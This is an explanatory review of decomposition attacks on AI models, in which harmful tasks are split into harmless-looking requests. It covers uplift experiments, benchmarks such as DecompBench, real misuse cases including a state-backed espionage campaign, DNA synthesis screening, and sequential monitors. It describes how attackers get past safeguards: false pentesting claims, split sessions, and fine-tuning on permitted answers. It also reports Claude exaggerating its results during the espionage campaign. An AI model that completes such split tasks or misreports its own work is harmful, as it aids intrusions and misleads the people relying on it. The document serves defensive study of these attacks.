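Russinovich and colleagues could not use the same three conditions for biology, because the companies' safeguards block direct requests, which hides what the frontier models can do. They worked with an expert to write requests and marking schemes for eight steps of a hypothetical attack, then had Grok-4.3 score the written answers from 0 to 100.

Gemma-4-31B averaged 62.3 when asked directly and 75.3 with the supporting software but no consultant. Consulting either GPT-5.5 or Grok-4.3 raised the average to 83.1. Of the 20.8-point gain, 13.0 points came from the software and 7.8 from consulting a frontier model. Some of the 13.0 points may not reflect better biology, because the software also gave the model context from the marking scheme.

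That contribution was largest, about 11 to 15 points, on steps where the request drew on laboratory science that many legitimate researchers use, and almost zero on one step close to the release of a weapon. GPT-5.5's input filter tended to block more consultations on the steps where the consultant helped least. So safeguards that judge single requests did reduce uplift when the request itself looked dangerous.

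Grok-4.3 was both the judge and one of the consultants. An expert reviewed the answers, but Russinovich and colleagues caution that a higher-scoring text may not make anyone more capable in the real world. *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning on Safeguarded Outputs* (Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues, 2026) supports this caution. It examines an older marking scheme for chemistry that counts technical keywords. When the researchers planted realistic mistakes in good answers, the scheme lowered the score for only 10.5% of those answers. The scheme agreed with human experts about which of two answers was better 75% of the time, compared with 72% for a rule that always picked the longer answer.

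Kaunismaa and colleagues developed a better replacement, in which a model compares each part of an answer with reference answers. It agreed with the experts 88% of the time but caught only 51% of the planted mistakes, and any mistake it missed might ruin a procedure in practice. Russinovich and colleagues' marking schemes are different and may work better, but it is hard to tell how much a gain of eight points on such a scale would raise the chance of success.

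### Learning from permitted answers

An attacker can also use a frontier model's answers as training material. Kaunismaa and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet how to make 5,000 harmless chemicals, then used the replies to train open models further (fine-tuning). They tested the resulting models on eight tasks about chemical weapons. Like research on decomposition attacks, the study tests the claim that answers a provider allows can together give an attacker an ability the provider means to withhold. The method is not strictly a decomposition attack, because the harmless questions are not parts of the harmful task.

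Their measure is the share of the gap between two models that the training closes:

recovered share = (trained − weak) / (strong − weak)

Each term is a model's average score. If the open model scores 2, the frontier model 4, and the open model after training 2.8, then training has recovered 0.8 of the 2-point gap, or 40%.

For Llama 3.3 70B, the recovered share was 39%. Kaunismaa and colleagues tested whether the frontier model was necessary by instead training the open model on its own answers or on a similar quantity of chemistry textbooks. Both brought little improvement and sometimes made the model worse. The researchers also controlled for length, since longer answers tend to earn higher marks. Under the keyword scheme, the recovered share was 61.5%, which shows how much the grading method can inflate a result.

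The subject of the training material mattered a great deal. Training on questions about making harmless organic chemicals recovered 34% in this comparison, compared with 29% for general organic chemistry, 17% for biology and 11% for inorganic chemistry. If the open model had merely picked up Claude's style, all the subjects should have worked about equally well. This also limits the attack, because the attacker has to find a harmless subject very close to the dangerous one.

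Safeguards made some difference here too. Training on openly harmful answers recovered 51%, so restricting the attacker to harmless ones cut the gain by about a third. A more capable source more than made up for this, as the same Llama model closed 71% of its original gap with Claude 3.5 Sonnet after training on harmless answers from Claude Opus 4. Such training can thus make the same open model more dangerous each time a better frontier model appears.

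### Do larger models give more useful pieces?

Liao and colleagues tested how the answering model's size affected the results, keeping the rest of the attack fixed. They used 600 harmful goals, 50 in each of 12 fields ranging from fraud to public safety. The same 14-billion-parameter model, with its refusals removed, wrote the five questions for each goal and later combined the answers. Four other models then compared the combined results in pairs and chose the one that would help more in practice.

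Within each family, larger models tended to do better. Qwen3-32B beat Qwen3-8B, which beat Qwen3-0.6B, and the two larger Gemma 3 models beat the smallest. Across families, results depended on both ability and willingness to answer. DeepSeek-Chat refused 11% of the questions outright, the highest rate of the eight models, and did worse than several open models that refused less. GPT-5.2, whose combined results were among the strongest, refused under 2% outright. It partially refused 19%, declining the request but still offering relevant information that the attacker's model could use.

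The judges often disagreed. When they compared GPT-5.2 with Qwen3-32B, all four chose the same winner for only 20.5% of the goals, and their agreement was barely better than chance. The ranking within families is more trustworthy than the ranking of the top two.

The experiment also compares answers rather than testing uplift. Liao and colleagues did not measure what the attacker's model could do alone, or what the answering models would have said if asked directly. In a separate scoring from 0 to 1, results based on the small Qwen3-0.6B averaged 0.85, against 0.98 for GPT-5.2. If a model that small can supply nearly everything the judges were looking for, either most of the goals were easy or the judges were too lenient.

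Liao and colleagues found a similar effect of size in a more controlled experiment, in which they trained small models from scratch. They broke 100 how-to instructions into separate facts and added the facts, but not the instructions themselves, to the training text. Wider models assigned a higher probability to the missing instructions. This supports the idea that larger models are better at recovering a whole from scattered parts, although the models tested were far smaller than any in commercial use.

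### What the attacker's model still has to do

How much the frontier model's answers help depends on how well the attacker's model uses them. One BountyBench task in Russinovich and colleagues' study illustrates this. Gemma-4-31B first searched its available files and identified what information it lacked. It then consulted the frontier model three times, testing each answer before asking the next question, and solved the task. Muse-Glimmer-30B, a model of almost the same size, made 18, 21 and 27 consultations in its three attempts with Claude Opus 4.8 and failed every time. It kept asking Claude to read files that only Muse-Glimmer could open, and it repeated questions Claude had already answered.

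A model that is good at solving tasks on its own is not necessarily good at using advice. Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.6-27B each solved 14 of the 43 BountyBench tasks unaided, but with GPT-5.5's help, Gemma solved three more and Qwen solved no more. Choosing what to ask, checking the reply and fitting it into unfinished work seem to be partly separate abilities from solving tasks unaided.

An attack can also fail because the agent is unable to carry out the steps. Kothamasu and colleagues examined the split tasks that seven agents failed to complete in DecompBench. Refusals accounted for 3% to 32% of the failures, depending on the agent. In the rest, the agent tried to do what the attacker asked but could not.

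The experiments suggest that uplift is greatest when the attacker's model can manage the work but cannot do it alone. In Jones and colleagues' code test, Llama 2 13B gained four points because it could do little with the help, Llama 2 70B gained about forty, and Mixtral, which needed less help, gained six. Although Gemma-4-12B had more CyBench tasks left to recover than Gemma-4-31B, it recovered fewer. Qwen3-235B already had enough knowledge of biology that help from GPT-5 did not raise its score.

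Better open models should therefore increase uplift by making attackers better at combining answers, but also reduce it by letting them do more tasks without any frontier model. Because of the second effect, uplift on today's test tasks may fall even while the danger from those tasks grows. The frontier model would then matter mainly for harder tasks, where its answers still improve on what the attacker's model can do alone.

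A person can also do the planning and checking, and an expert may do both far better than a model that runs on a single machine. Brown and colleagues suggest that a weak model can be a cheap, imperfect substitute for a non-expert human attacker. Only trials with human participants can show how good a substitute it is.

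## Has the method led to harm outside the laboratory?

The method has led to harm, at least in computer intrusion. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) is the first detailed public account, and investigators have since found attackers splitting up their work in several other operations. There is less evidence of physical harm, and the clearest recorded attempt to build a weapon this way apparently ended in a failed test.

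### A state-backed espionage campaign

Anthropic attributes the 2025 campaign to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. Human operators chose about 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The group's software used Claude to break each attack into narrow technical jobs, such as scanning for weaknesses or testing stolen passwords, and pass them to other instances of Claude. Each job looked legitimate on its own. The software kept track of the attack and combined the results across sessions.

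The operators also falsely told Claude that they worked for legitimate cybersecurity firms and were testing defences. Security testers scan the same networks with the same tools as intruders, so the story made any signs of an attack that the splitting didn't hide look innocent. Anthropic calls this role-play "the key" to getting Claude to take part, and it doesn't estimate how much the splitting added.

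Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. At its peak, the operation sent thousands of requests, several per second. The sustained activity led Anthropic to detect the campaign in mid-September 2025. Over the next ten days, the company banned accounts as it found them and notified affected organisations.

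By then, the group had broken into a handful of its targets and taken credentials and internal data. Claude had also exaggerated its results, reporting passwords that did not work and presenting public information as important discoveries, so the operators had to check everything.

The group relied mostly on ordinary open-source security tools, which suggests that Claude contributed labour more than new techniques. A well-funded state group could presumably have hired people to do much of this work. Anthropic worries more that groups without such resources can now attempt it too.

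A smaller case gives better evidence that splitting itself makes a difference. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, describes an Iranian actor who used free Claude accounts to build spying software and fake login pages aimed at people in Iran. The actor divided the projects into web-development requests that were each benign. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, but its safeguards worked less consistently once the actor spread the work over later, smaller sessions.

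Because the same actor asked for similar tools in both ways, this is about as close to a controlled comparison as a case record is likely to get, but Anthropic gives no refusal rate for the fragmented requests and no count of victims. It says the actor used Claude to build and test the tools rather than to run live operations.

### What attackers' own records contain

In August 2026, Cisco's threat intelligence group, Talos, published a study of attackers' prompt logs, which AI coding tools save on the user's machine. The attackers had accidentally exposed the logs online, according to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026).

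The study's clearest example of splitting is Hephaestus, a toolkit that ran intrusions without human help. Its operators divided the work among more than a dozen agents, which had narrow roles and followed 15 numbered playbooks. No agent had the full objective, and the instructions used neutral wording. Talos found little or no sign that any model objected. The campaigns ran for several months and compromised a series of victims, mainly in Southeast Asia.

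Talos found that attackers in the logs usually just claimed to have permission, which is simpler than splitting a task, although *Cybercriminals Bypass AI Safety Controls by Splitting Malicious Tasks* (Mascellino, 2026), a news report on the study, leads with splitting. One person with little programming knowledge had a model build a tool for flooding websites with traffic, saying it was for testing home defences. The model began to object only after it had supplied the basic tool, and by then the person seemed to control nearly 2,000 Android TVs that could send the traffic. Another attacker was refused and switched to a model without safeguards, whose agent then copied the records of more than 1,300 users from an app.

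Talos does not count how often each method appeared, so the logs can't show how common splitting is. They do suggest that it might be uncommon because planning subtasks and combining the answers takes effort, and few attackers will bother if a one-line claim works. Splitting could become more common if models stopped accepting such claims.

The logs also support the experimental finding that results depend on what the attacker can do with the answers. Novices produced working tools but could not improve or repair them, while skilled operators built platforms that Talos considered highly effective.

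### Fraud and influence campaigns

Fraudsters and propagandists often need many small pieces of writing, so their work is easy to divide into separate requests. The June edition of OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) covers ten cases, including deceptive employment schemes and covert influence attempts that may have links to Russia and Iran. A request to improve a job application or translate a political post looks the same whether or not the sender will use the text under a false identity.

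Some of these groups also divide work between models. In the October 2025 edition of the same report, OpenAI describes a probable Russian influence operation that used ChatGPT to write video prompts, apparently for other models. In *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (February 2026), OpenAI warns that attackers may use different models at different stages of their work. A provider that sees only one stage may have little reason to object. But people also use different models because some are better at video and others at text, so using several is not in itself evidence that someone is trying to avoid refusals.

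Influence operations often reach few people. Anthropic traced about 70 fake news sites to a French advertising agency, which had used Claude to write articles and to rewrite real ones with a political slant. The sites published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, but most of those Anthropic identified drew little visible response. An operation in the Central African Republic reached a wider audience because a radio station broadcast its material every day.

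A dating fraud in the same Anthropic report had a more measurable effect. An app studio in China advertised its dating service as fully human while Claude played most of the people on it. In two weeks of April 2026, more than 4,700 invented personas talked with at least 25,000 people, who had to pay to keep chatting. The instructions looked to Claude like those for an ordinary companion app, and no single exchange revealed the whole scheme. The studio repeated one kind of request instead of combining answers to different ones, so this was not strictly a decomposition attack. But it exploited the same weakness, because Claude did not have the information that would have shown the messages were harmful.

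### Asking about a plan piece by piece

A person planning something harmful may ask about it in small pieces without intending to deceive the model, since people usually ask about a project one problem at a time.

The best-known disputed case is the explosion outside the Trump International Hotel in Las Vegas on 1 January 2025. A US Army soldier loaded a rented Tesla Cybertruck with fireworks and fuel, and shot himself just before it blew up. Seven other people had minor injuries. Police said he had asked ChatGPT about explosives, ammunition and fireworks while planning the attack. OpenAI said ChatGPT had given information already available on the internet and had warned against harmful or illegal activity.

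The case resembles a decomposition attack in that the soldier collected separate answers and used them together for a violent purpose. But nothing in the police account suggests that he chose small questions to avoid a refusal. If the answers were as easy to find elsewhere as OpenAI says, they also gave him little additional help. The case is therefore weak evidence for decomposition as a deliberate method.

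Anthropic's 2026 report has a clearer example of work that is naturally done in small pieces. A procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau used Claude to find suppliers, request quotes and draft tender documents for goods with both civilian and military uses. Anthropic says the activity was hard to identify because each request seemed mundane. But the manager probably was not splitting the task to hide its purpose from Claude, since the manager also had Claude write briefings that openly described the purchases as a way around European trade controls.

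Whether a user means to deceive affects a monitor that reads past requests, but not a safeguard that checks each request separately. People who aren't hiding anything may ask all their questions from one account and even state their purpose, while a deliberate attacker has reason to avoid doing either.

### How far case records can be trusted

Providers can report only the misuse that they find. For one study of cyber misuse, Anthropic examined 832 accounts that it had already banned. An attacker who split a task well enough to escape notice would not be among them. The Talos logs did not depend on a provider noticing anything, but they come from attackers careless enough to leave them exposed. Both sources probably miss the most careful attackers, who are also the most likely to split their work well.

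Anthropic also selects which cases to publish, and its 2026 report describes the cases it includes as the most notable and novel rather than typical. Only one of them, a case of copying a model's abilities, involved Anthropic's most capable models, Claude Fable and Claude Mythos. The stronger safeguards on those models may have kept attackers away, or Anthropic may have missed some misuse.

A provider also usually cannot see what happens in an operation after the answers leave its service. Anthropic says this about influence campaigns, and it relies on public reporting and other companies' data to learn what happened next.

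It is even harder to know what the attackers could have done without the model. Anthropic looks for uplift in the speed, scale and depth of an operation, and concludes that individuals now run campaigns that would have needed many skilled people a year earlier. This is an informed judgement, since its investigators have seen the records, but they had no similar attackers working without a model for comparison.

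### From written answers to laboratory work

Help with software can still leave a group far from a working weapon. A group in northern Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles, splitting the work so that no single session revealed the group's full intent. Claude's safeguards blocked many of the requests, but not all. The group test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and within hours asked Claude what had gone wrong. Anthropic found the activity through its own investigations and banned the accounts, but the group had already built simulation tools that work without Claude.

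These engineers already had hardware and expertise. Researchers need a comparison group to find out what a model adds for people who have neither. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind. One of the trial's researchers recalls in a post for the evaluation group METR (2026) that in early 2025 OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. But written tests like this left it unclear whether a novice could turn such answers into laboratory results.

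Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to two groups. One group could use only the internet, while the other could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone on tasks that together resemble the production of a virus from its genetic sequence. They had a fully equipped laboratory and a list of goals, but no protocols and no training beyond safety and the use of language models. The main measure was how many participants completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus.

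| Outcome | Internet and models | Internet only | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 0.759 |
| Growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% | 0.059 |
| Growing cells, regular attenders only | 51 of 64 (79.7%) | 40 of 64 (62.5%) | 0.025 |

The models ran without safety classifiers, so participants had much less need to split their requests than an attacker using a commercial service would. Someone with the same skills who had to split requests into harmless-looking pieces would probably have done no better. The trial therefore gives a rough upper limit on how much a decomposition attack on those models could have helped a novice.

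That limit is imprecise because so few people finished. The 95% confidence interval for the main result runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have done anything from cutting the completion rate by about three quarters to more than doubling it. In an analysis added afterwards, the researchers pooled all the tasks and estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62. Participants with models also got further on 21 of the 22 tracked steps. The models probably helped a little, mostly by getting people started.

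One explanation is that novices lacked hands-on skill, which a text answer cannot supply. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any model. The DNA task also seemed to support this explanation. Of the 60 people in the model group who requested materials, 56 asked for the right ones, but only 12 went on to assemble the DNA correctly.

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, went back to the laboratory notebooks and found a different pattern. Many participants had requested both right and wrong DNA fragments, then used the wrong ones. By their last attempt, 27 people had the wrong fragments and another 4 had the wrong method. Only 29 had a plan that could have worked, so the success rate for the lab work itself was 12 out of 29 (41%) rather than 12 out of 56 (21%).

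The models caused part of this trouble by often giving incorrect advice. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle poorly written questions better, so a new trial might find more uplift. They acknowledge that people who chose the wrong fragments might have failed at the bench anyway. Better advice would not have solved everything, since 17 of the 29 people with a workable plan still did not succeed.

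Hands-on skill may also be a weaker barrier than it seems. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argue from their own laboratory experience that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only basic skills. The trial offers some support, since more than half of the internet-only group learned to grow cells, and five of them completed all three core tasks without a model. But the group had a ready-made laboratory, and half of all participants in the trial came from biological fields.

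Novices are only part of the concern. The five biology cases in Anthropic's 2026 report all involve working scientists, whom the company does not accuse of intending harm. One spent weeks planning bird flu experiments with Claude, but classifiers on the stronger models confined the work to weaker ones, and Anthropic judged the help mainly clerical. In another case, Claude Opus 5 took about an hour to draft a complete grant application for research on the virus family that includes smallpox. The classifiers did not block it because it explicitly focused on weakening the virus. People who already work in laboratories don't face the novices' main obstacle, so the trial is weak evidence of how much they could gain from better answers.

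## Can one harmless-looking request reveal the plan behind it?

A single harmless-looking request can sometimes reveal the plan behind it, because a few requests make little sense outside one particular project. For example, someone who asks how to melt chocolate could be making many desserts, but someone who asks how to stick cream puffs into a tall cone with caramel is almost certainly making a croquembouche, a French wedding cake, even if they never name it.

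Only someone who knows the steps of a harmful plan can recognize one of them in a single request. A safeguard that looked for such steps would therefore need a catalogue of known hazardous workflows, each broken down into steps. It would also need a way to match requests to steps regardless of wording, and an estimate of how specific each step is to harmful workflows.

### How much a step gives away

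Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows why specificity matters so much:

odds after the request = odds before × (rate among attackers / rate among everyone else)

A request reveals more about the sender's plan when fewer other users make it. Suppose one user in 100,000 is an attacker pursuing a harmful project, and every attacker asks for help with a particular step. If one in 1,000 other users asks for the same help, the request raises the chance that the sender is an attacker from 0.001% to about 1%. If only one in a million other users asks for it, the chance rises to about 91%.

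The catalogue would match the request to the same step in both cases. The cases differ in how often that step occurs in legitimate work. Studying the harmful project won't reveal this, so the people who compile the catalogue also need to know what biologists, programmers or accountants ordinarily ask for. Even then, a match shows what the request provides but not whether the person asking will misuse it.

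### When every step is ordinary

DecompBench is meant for testing agents, but it contains something close to a workflow catalogue. Kothamasu and colleagues first listed 335 actions that an agent could take with the software in their test environment, such as querying a database or posting a message. They then wrote 101 plans by hand, covering eight kinds of harm, including data theft, financial crime and tampering with audit records. Each plan is a graph of abstract steps, with links showing which steps depend on which.

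All 335 actions are neutral. Even if a safeguard correctly matched a request to "query a database", the match would be almost no help in detecting harm, because office software routinely queries databases. Any sign of harm would have to come from the details of the request or from the other steps.

The researchers turned the plans into 253 tasks, with six subtasks each on average. Llama Guard 4 labelled 97.3% of the subtasks benign, Granite Guardian 97.0% and Qwen3Guard 96.5%. These labels matched human judgements 95% to 99% of the time on a sample of 150 subtasks, so the guard models missed little that a person would have caught. The figures are high partly because the researchers designed the subtasks to look harmless, and a careless attacker's requests might stand out more.

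If each piece had a 3% chance of being flagged, independently of the others, about 17% of six-part tasks would contain at least one flagged piece (1 − 0.97⁶). To judge whether a flag indicates a harmful task, a service would also need to know how often the guard models flag honest requests for the same operations, and these figures cover only pieces of harmful tasks.

Seven agents then attempted each task twice, once as a single request and once in pieces. The researchers cleared the conversation after every piece, so only the changes to files and databases carried over. They counted a task as refused if the agent declined any piece of it, and as completed only if every required change was in place.

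| Outcome | Whole task | In pieces |
|---|---|---|
| Refused, six agents | 88.3% to 96.4% | 5.5% to 16.6% |
| Refused, Qwen3-Coder-30B | 23.8% | 1.8% |
| Completed, six agents | 2.8% at most | 42.7% to 68.3% |
| Completed, Qwen3-Coder-30B | 15.7% | 32.0% |

The six agents, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, clearly recognised the harmful tasks when they saw them whole. Those two completed fewer split tasks than the smaller GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, but Kothamasu and colleagues attribute this to overthinking rather than better detection of the plan.

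Fewer refusals explain only part of the rise in completed tasks. Qwen3-Coder-30B refused less than a quarter of the whole tasks but completed only 15.7%, so it must have failed at many it was willing to do. Its score doubled when the tasks were split into pieces, probably because short instructions are easier to carry out. A small Llama model with its refusals removed completed none of the whole tasks. The researchers did not give it the pieces, so the test does not show how many pieces an attacker could have handled without a stronger agent.

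A much smaller study, *Semantic Intent Fragmentation* by Ahad, Hossain and colleagues, had a similar result. Classifiers that checked each step separately passed every step in 14 office scenarios, while checks on the whole plan caught all ten confirmed violations. That catch rate was guaranteed, however, because a violation counted as confirmed only if one of the whole-plan checks had flagged it.

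### What a partial refusal still provides

The models in Liao and colleagues' experiment could refuse any of the 3,000 neutrally worded questions that seemed suspicious, although they had no catalogue.

| Model | Full refusal | Partial refusal | No refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Chat | 11.1% | 5.0% | 84.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.8% | 19.2% | 79.0% |
| Gemma3-27B | 5.4% | 8.7% | 85.9% |
| Gemma3-12B | 3.2% | 11.2% | 85.6% |
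| Gemma3-1B | 1.9% | 3.5% | 94.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 1.2% | 4.1% | 94.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.7% | 4.5% | 94.8% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.2% | 1.2% | 98.6% |

Despite its many partial refusals, GPT-5.2 gave the attacker's model some of the most useful material. Unlike a full refusal, which leaves almost nothing to work with, a partial refusal may withhold only a detail that the attacker can find elsewhere or do without. Suppose the robot hobbyist asks which battery to buy for a motor that draws a high current when it starts. If the model declines to recommend a product but explains which rating on the label matters, the hobbyist can still choose a suitable battery.

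If GPT-5.2's refusals were independent across the five questions for each goal, about 91% of the goals would get through without a full refusal, while about two thirds would meet at least one partial refusal. Refusals probably cluster on the most suspicious goals, which would leave even more goals with no refusals.

The smallest model in each family refused least. Larger models might be better at recognising fragments of a harmful plan, or they might just be more cautious about certain subjects. These rates cover only questions derived from harmful goals, so we can't tell from them which explanation is right. A model that partially refused a fifth of all chemistry questions, including honest ones, would be responding to the subject rather than recognising a plan.

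### How DNA suppliers check fragments

The closest working precedent is the screening of gene orders in biology. A researcher who needs a gene can send its sequence, a string of the letters A, C, G and T, to a company that makes it and ships it. According to *Practical Questions for Securing Nucleic Acid Synthesis*, good practice is to verify the customer's identity and compare the order with a list of "sequences of concern", which contribute to disease or toxicity. If part of the order matches, staff check that the customer has a legitimate use for it. *Implementing emerging customer screening standards for nucleic acid synthesis* finds that recent standards agree on this tiered approach, which spares most customers the extra questions.

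The longer a DNA match is, the less likely it is to be a coincidence. There are only about a million possible ten-letter sequences, so any one of them would appear by chance roughly 3,000 times in a random string as long as the human genome. There are about 10³⁰ possible 50-letter sequences, so a chance match is practically impossible. But related organisms share long stretches of DNA, so a 50-letter match can still come from something harmless.

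US officials have moved towards checking shorter stretches of genetic sequence. The 2024 federal framework, which the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security summarises, had suppliers check each stretch of 200 letters, or nucleotides, with a reduction to 50 due in October 2026. The health department's voluntary 2023 guidance had already recommended 50, according to ASPR's *Synthetic nucleic acid screening*. Checking shorter stretches makes dangerous fragments harder to miss, but each match gives less information about what the customer is making.

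In tests, screening software has recognised even short fragments, though some programs did so more reliably than others. Horvitz (2026), in *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, still sees an urgent need for different approaches.

### Orders split between suppliers

DNA screening is vulnerable to a similar decomposition attack. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology warns in a Chinese-language news report (王, 2026, *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*) that someone could order many short pieces from different suppliers and join them. The advocacy group ARI attributes this weakness to systems that evaluate individual orders instead of the purpose of all of them together (*Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework*, 2025).

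A supplier can deal with part of the problem alone. Gemler, Flyangolts and colleagues (2026), who include staff of the DNA manufacturer Twist Bioscience, argue in *A perspective and demonstration of an approach to screening synthetic nucleic acid* that suppliers should judge a fragment together with others in the same order or in other orders. They propose measuring, among other things, the share of a gene or genome that the fragments cover. If a gene has 1,000 letters, one 50-letter fragment covers 5% of it, and twelve that don't overlap cover 60%. Unlike a check on one fragment, this measures progress towards the whole sequence, but the supplier can count only the fragments it knows about.

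Current US rules improve the checks at each supplier more than the view across suppliers. Federal guidance was voluntary when it first appeared in 2010, and, as *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026) recounts, a 2025 executive order overturned an earlier attempt to make screening a condition of research funding. On 5 November 2026, the White House issued a new national policy. It obliges laboratories with federal life-science funding to buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, only from approved suppliers. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, an analysis from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, sets out what those suppliers must do:

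- submit every order of 50 or more nucleotides to a screener verified by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST)
- verify their customers and report flagged orders
- keep records for at least eight years

The policy takes full effect in October 2027. It does not cover privately funded buyers, and NTI wants Congress to combine two pending bills, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, into a law that covers the whole market. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) describes parallel initiatives in the United Kingdom, the European Union and New Zealand.

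Eight years of records could help investigators reconstruct a split purchase afterwards. To stop one before the last piece ships, someone would have to compare records from several suppliers while the orders were still coming in. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech* reports that recent proposals converge on some form of information sharing for this purpose. In June 2026, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI and DNA manufacturers signed an open letter calling for compulsory screening and recordkeeping, according to FAI (2026), one of its organisers. The letter, *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping*, mentions sequences that would not raise concern in isolation, and argues that people are less likely to misuse DNA if they know their orders are traceable.

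Confidentiality makes it hard for suppliers to share sequences. Sequences can be valuable trade secrets, and *Developing a Common Global Baseline for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* notes that suppliers generally promise in their contracts not to pass them to third parties. *More Than Just A, T, C, and G* explains that one service, SecureDNA, encodes sequences before checking them, so it never has access to the order itself. This keeps the order confidential while it is checked against a list, but linking orders also requires some record of which customer placed them.

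A language model service would have a harder job than a DNA supplier, because a user can phrase the same question in countless ways, while a DNA sequence has an exact spelling. Chatbot users also expect an answer within seconds, but a supplier can hold an order while staff make enquiries. The supplier also has a delivery address, and often a laboratory's name, to help it judge whether the order makes sense.

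### Unknown plans and dangerous lists

A catalogue can contain only what its compilers know. In its official guidance for DNA suppliers, ASPR (2023) expects screening to expand as scientists identify more sequences that contribute to disease or toxicity. Even a complete list would cover only orders for synthesised DNA, and Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University points out in 王's report that people can modify DNA in many ways without having it synthesised from scratch. DecompBench has similar gaps, since it covers only eight kinds of harm, all in English and within one set of software tools.

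An incomplete catalogue can still stop people who depend on known methods. A US commission on biotechnology expected DNA screening to work best against accidental orders and unsophisticated buyers who try to obtain dangerous material directly (NSCEB, *Gene Synthesis Screening*, 2024). Many attackers who use language models may also depend on known methods, because someone who needs a model's help with the steps is less likely to invent a new plan. Catalogues will be less effective against these attackers if models become good at proposing methods that no catalogue contains.

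The second objection is that a good catalogue would itself be dangerous. A list of hazardous workflows, broken into steps, is a collection of plans, and rating how suspicious each step looks would make it even more useful to an attacker. Researchers already hold back some material for this reason. Kothamasu and colleagues say they will restrict access to DecompBench, and Liao and colleagues withhold prompts and outputs that someone could act on.

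In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad and colleagues (2026) propose "strategic ambiguity" in DNA screening, which means disclosing little enough that a malicious buyer can't easily tell which suppliers might let an order through. CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* explains that the US government will publish a list of approved suppliers under its new policy. Laboratories need the list to know where they may buy, but publishing it is in tension with strategic ambiguity.

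Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find. Outside researchers can't check a hidden catalogue for gaps, and users whose honest requests match an entry can't tell why the service refused them. An official tester could help find the gaps. Under the US policy, NIST will maintain the list of sequences and test both screeners and suppliers by trying to get past their checks. Drew Endy of Stanford University, also quoted by 王, doubts whether NIST will have the money to do all this in the short time allowed.

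## Can a monitor that remembers one user's requests catch the attack?

A monitor that remembers earlier requests can catch many decomposition attacks if all the subtasks arrive in one conversation or under one account. This is the best case for the defender, because the service has every subtask and only has to detect that they are related.

Bayes' rule shows why memory helps. Suppose again that one user in 100,000 is an attacker, and that attackers are ten times as likely as other users to send each of five requests. One such request raises the chance that the sender is an attacker to only 0.01%. If the requests are independent, the ratios multiply, and all five together raise the chance to about 50%. In practice they are rarely independent. Someone who asks about motor torque for a harmless robot will probably ask about batteries too, so the second question adds less than another factor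 of ten. How much a service gains from memory therefore depends on how often harmless users send the same combination of requests.

### Reading the conversation as it grows

A *sequential monitor* is a separate model that runs after each new request and reads it together with all the earlier ones. It estimates the probability that the requests together serve a harmful goal. If the estimate passes a chosen threshold, the service stops the session before the agent acts on the latest request. Otherwise the agent continues. In the robotics project, the monitor would at first see only a question about batteries. By the third question, a small robot would be one of the likelier explanations.

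Chen and colleagues tested this design in *Monitoring Decomposition Attacks with Lightweight Sequential Monitors* (2025). Their dataset, DecomposedHarm, has 4,634 tasks that involve using software tools, generating images or answering questions, and each task has a version split into harmless-looking pieces. Without a monitor, the attacks succeeded 87% of the time on average against GPT-4o. With carefully written instructions, a small, cheap model used as the monitor had a defence success rate of 93%, better than the guard model Llama Guard 4 or the reasoning model o3-mini. Chen and colleagues report that it also cut costs by 90% and delay by 50%, and call this kind of defence "surprisingly easy".

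The monitor's instructions come in several versions. Pramod and colleagues, who reused them word for word in their own benchmark, describe one that has the monitor estimate the probability that the requests are malicious. Another has it propose up to five goals the user might have, rate the harm of each, and report the highest rating. The monitor reads input from the user and the tools, but not the agent's replies.

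The scoring behind the 93% credits any flag raised at or before the request that makes the harmful goal achievable. In 479 of the 582 harmful agent tasks, that request is the last one, so a monitor that flagged the first request would get as much credit as one that waited for real evidence.

Rereading the list also takes more compute as a conversation grows. For seven requests, the median in those agent tasks, a sequential monitor reads 1 + 2 + … + 7 = 28 requests, four times as many as a monitor that reads each request once. For 70 requests of similar length, it reads 2,485, or about 35 times as many. A small model makes this practical, and Pramod and colleagues' results suggest that small models are good enough. Even a model with 2 billion parameters reached an AUC above 0.90 when it read the whole conversation.

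Other designs combine the evidence differently. Ma, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *THRD*, keep a running risk score:

score = R + (1 − (R − 1)/4) × H

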